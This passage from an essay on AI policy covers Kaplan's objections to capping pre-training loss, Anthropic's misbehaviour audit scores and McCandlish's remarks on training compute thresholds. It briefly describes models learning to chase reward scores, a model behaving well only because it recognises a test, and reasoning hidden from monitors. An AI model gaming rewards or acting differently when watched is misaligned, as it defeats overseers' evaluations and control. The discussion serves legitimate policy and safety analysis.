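| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". In 2020 he and his colleagues had warned that a smooth curve might hide changes in what models can do. Brown's third prediction, that a lower loss usually means better results, held for GPT-3 and its smaller versions because they had all gone through the same kind of training. It no longer works for ranking models that have had very different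 amounts of reinforcement learning.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make their loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. For example, they could change how training winds down or train partly towards a different target, and the finished product might be just as good. Customers don't pay for a low loss. A company that wanted to score worse on a general test of ability, however, would have to sell a worse product or lie.

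People outside Anthropic who want AI to slow down share this concern. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) also call the measure easy to game, and think a limit on it would be good, but not as good as other proposals. They note that Pachocki had also listed advances outside the first stage of training as a problem. So Kaplan's objections can't be put down only to rivalry, although Anthropic has an interest in which limits the industry adopts.

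Kaplan's third objection is the most debatable. He argues that if laboratories are not allowed to improve the first stage of training, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning on smaller models, which could be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave in other ways. He cites as evidence an automated audit of four recent Claude models, in which lower scores mean less misbehaviour. The smallest model, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, and scores fell steadily as the models got larger, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

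机器之心 reports that Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware of being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being tested. The comparison is also indirect, since it compares models of different sizes rather than varying how much reinforcement learning a single model received. Kaplan concedes that stronger first-stage training has its own danger, because such models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and people can't monitor that reasoning. He expects the monitoring models to improve as well.

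Kaplan would keep using loss as an early warning and add tests of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would have outside evaluators work inside the companies to check the results. He also supports Amodei's idea that a laboratory should wait some days after training a new model before using it for AI research.

Kaplan thinks AI could now advance too fast. He can believe this without thinking the 2020 paper was a mistake, because the dangers he describes come from systems far stronger than GPT-3. He could even count the proposal as a benefit of publishing, since the measurements that helped companies justify larger models now give them a shared way to discuss limits.

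### McCandlish on computing power

McCandlish, who led the scaling-laws paper with Kaplan, gives less information than anyone else in the founders' video. His only clearly identifiable remark there is about how Kaplan recruited him. On the day of Kaplan's post, McCandlish disclosed on X that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", had each used less than 10^26 computing operations in training, and many had used far less.

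That is still about 320 times what GPT-3 needed. But California's and New York's AI laws use 10^26 operations as the threshold for their strictest duties, so some of the world's best models may fall below it. McCandlish said this mattered for regulation and for efforts to slow AI. According to 机器之心, Anthropic had been asking since June for a threshold ten times lower.

"Most" allows for exceptions, and another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out in the discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more computing. backslashN thought the figures were bad news for international agreements that rely on tracking large computing clusters, because dangerous models might soon need less computing than the agreements would monitor.

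Kaplan attributes the low figures to rapid improvement in training methods. He says better methods now account for most of the growth in models' ability, though laboratories still need enormous computing power to run experiments and produce training data. Neither man was discussing his responsibility for the 2020 work. But if methods matter this much, publishing them matters too, because a rival can use a better method without buying a larger computer.
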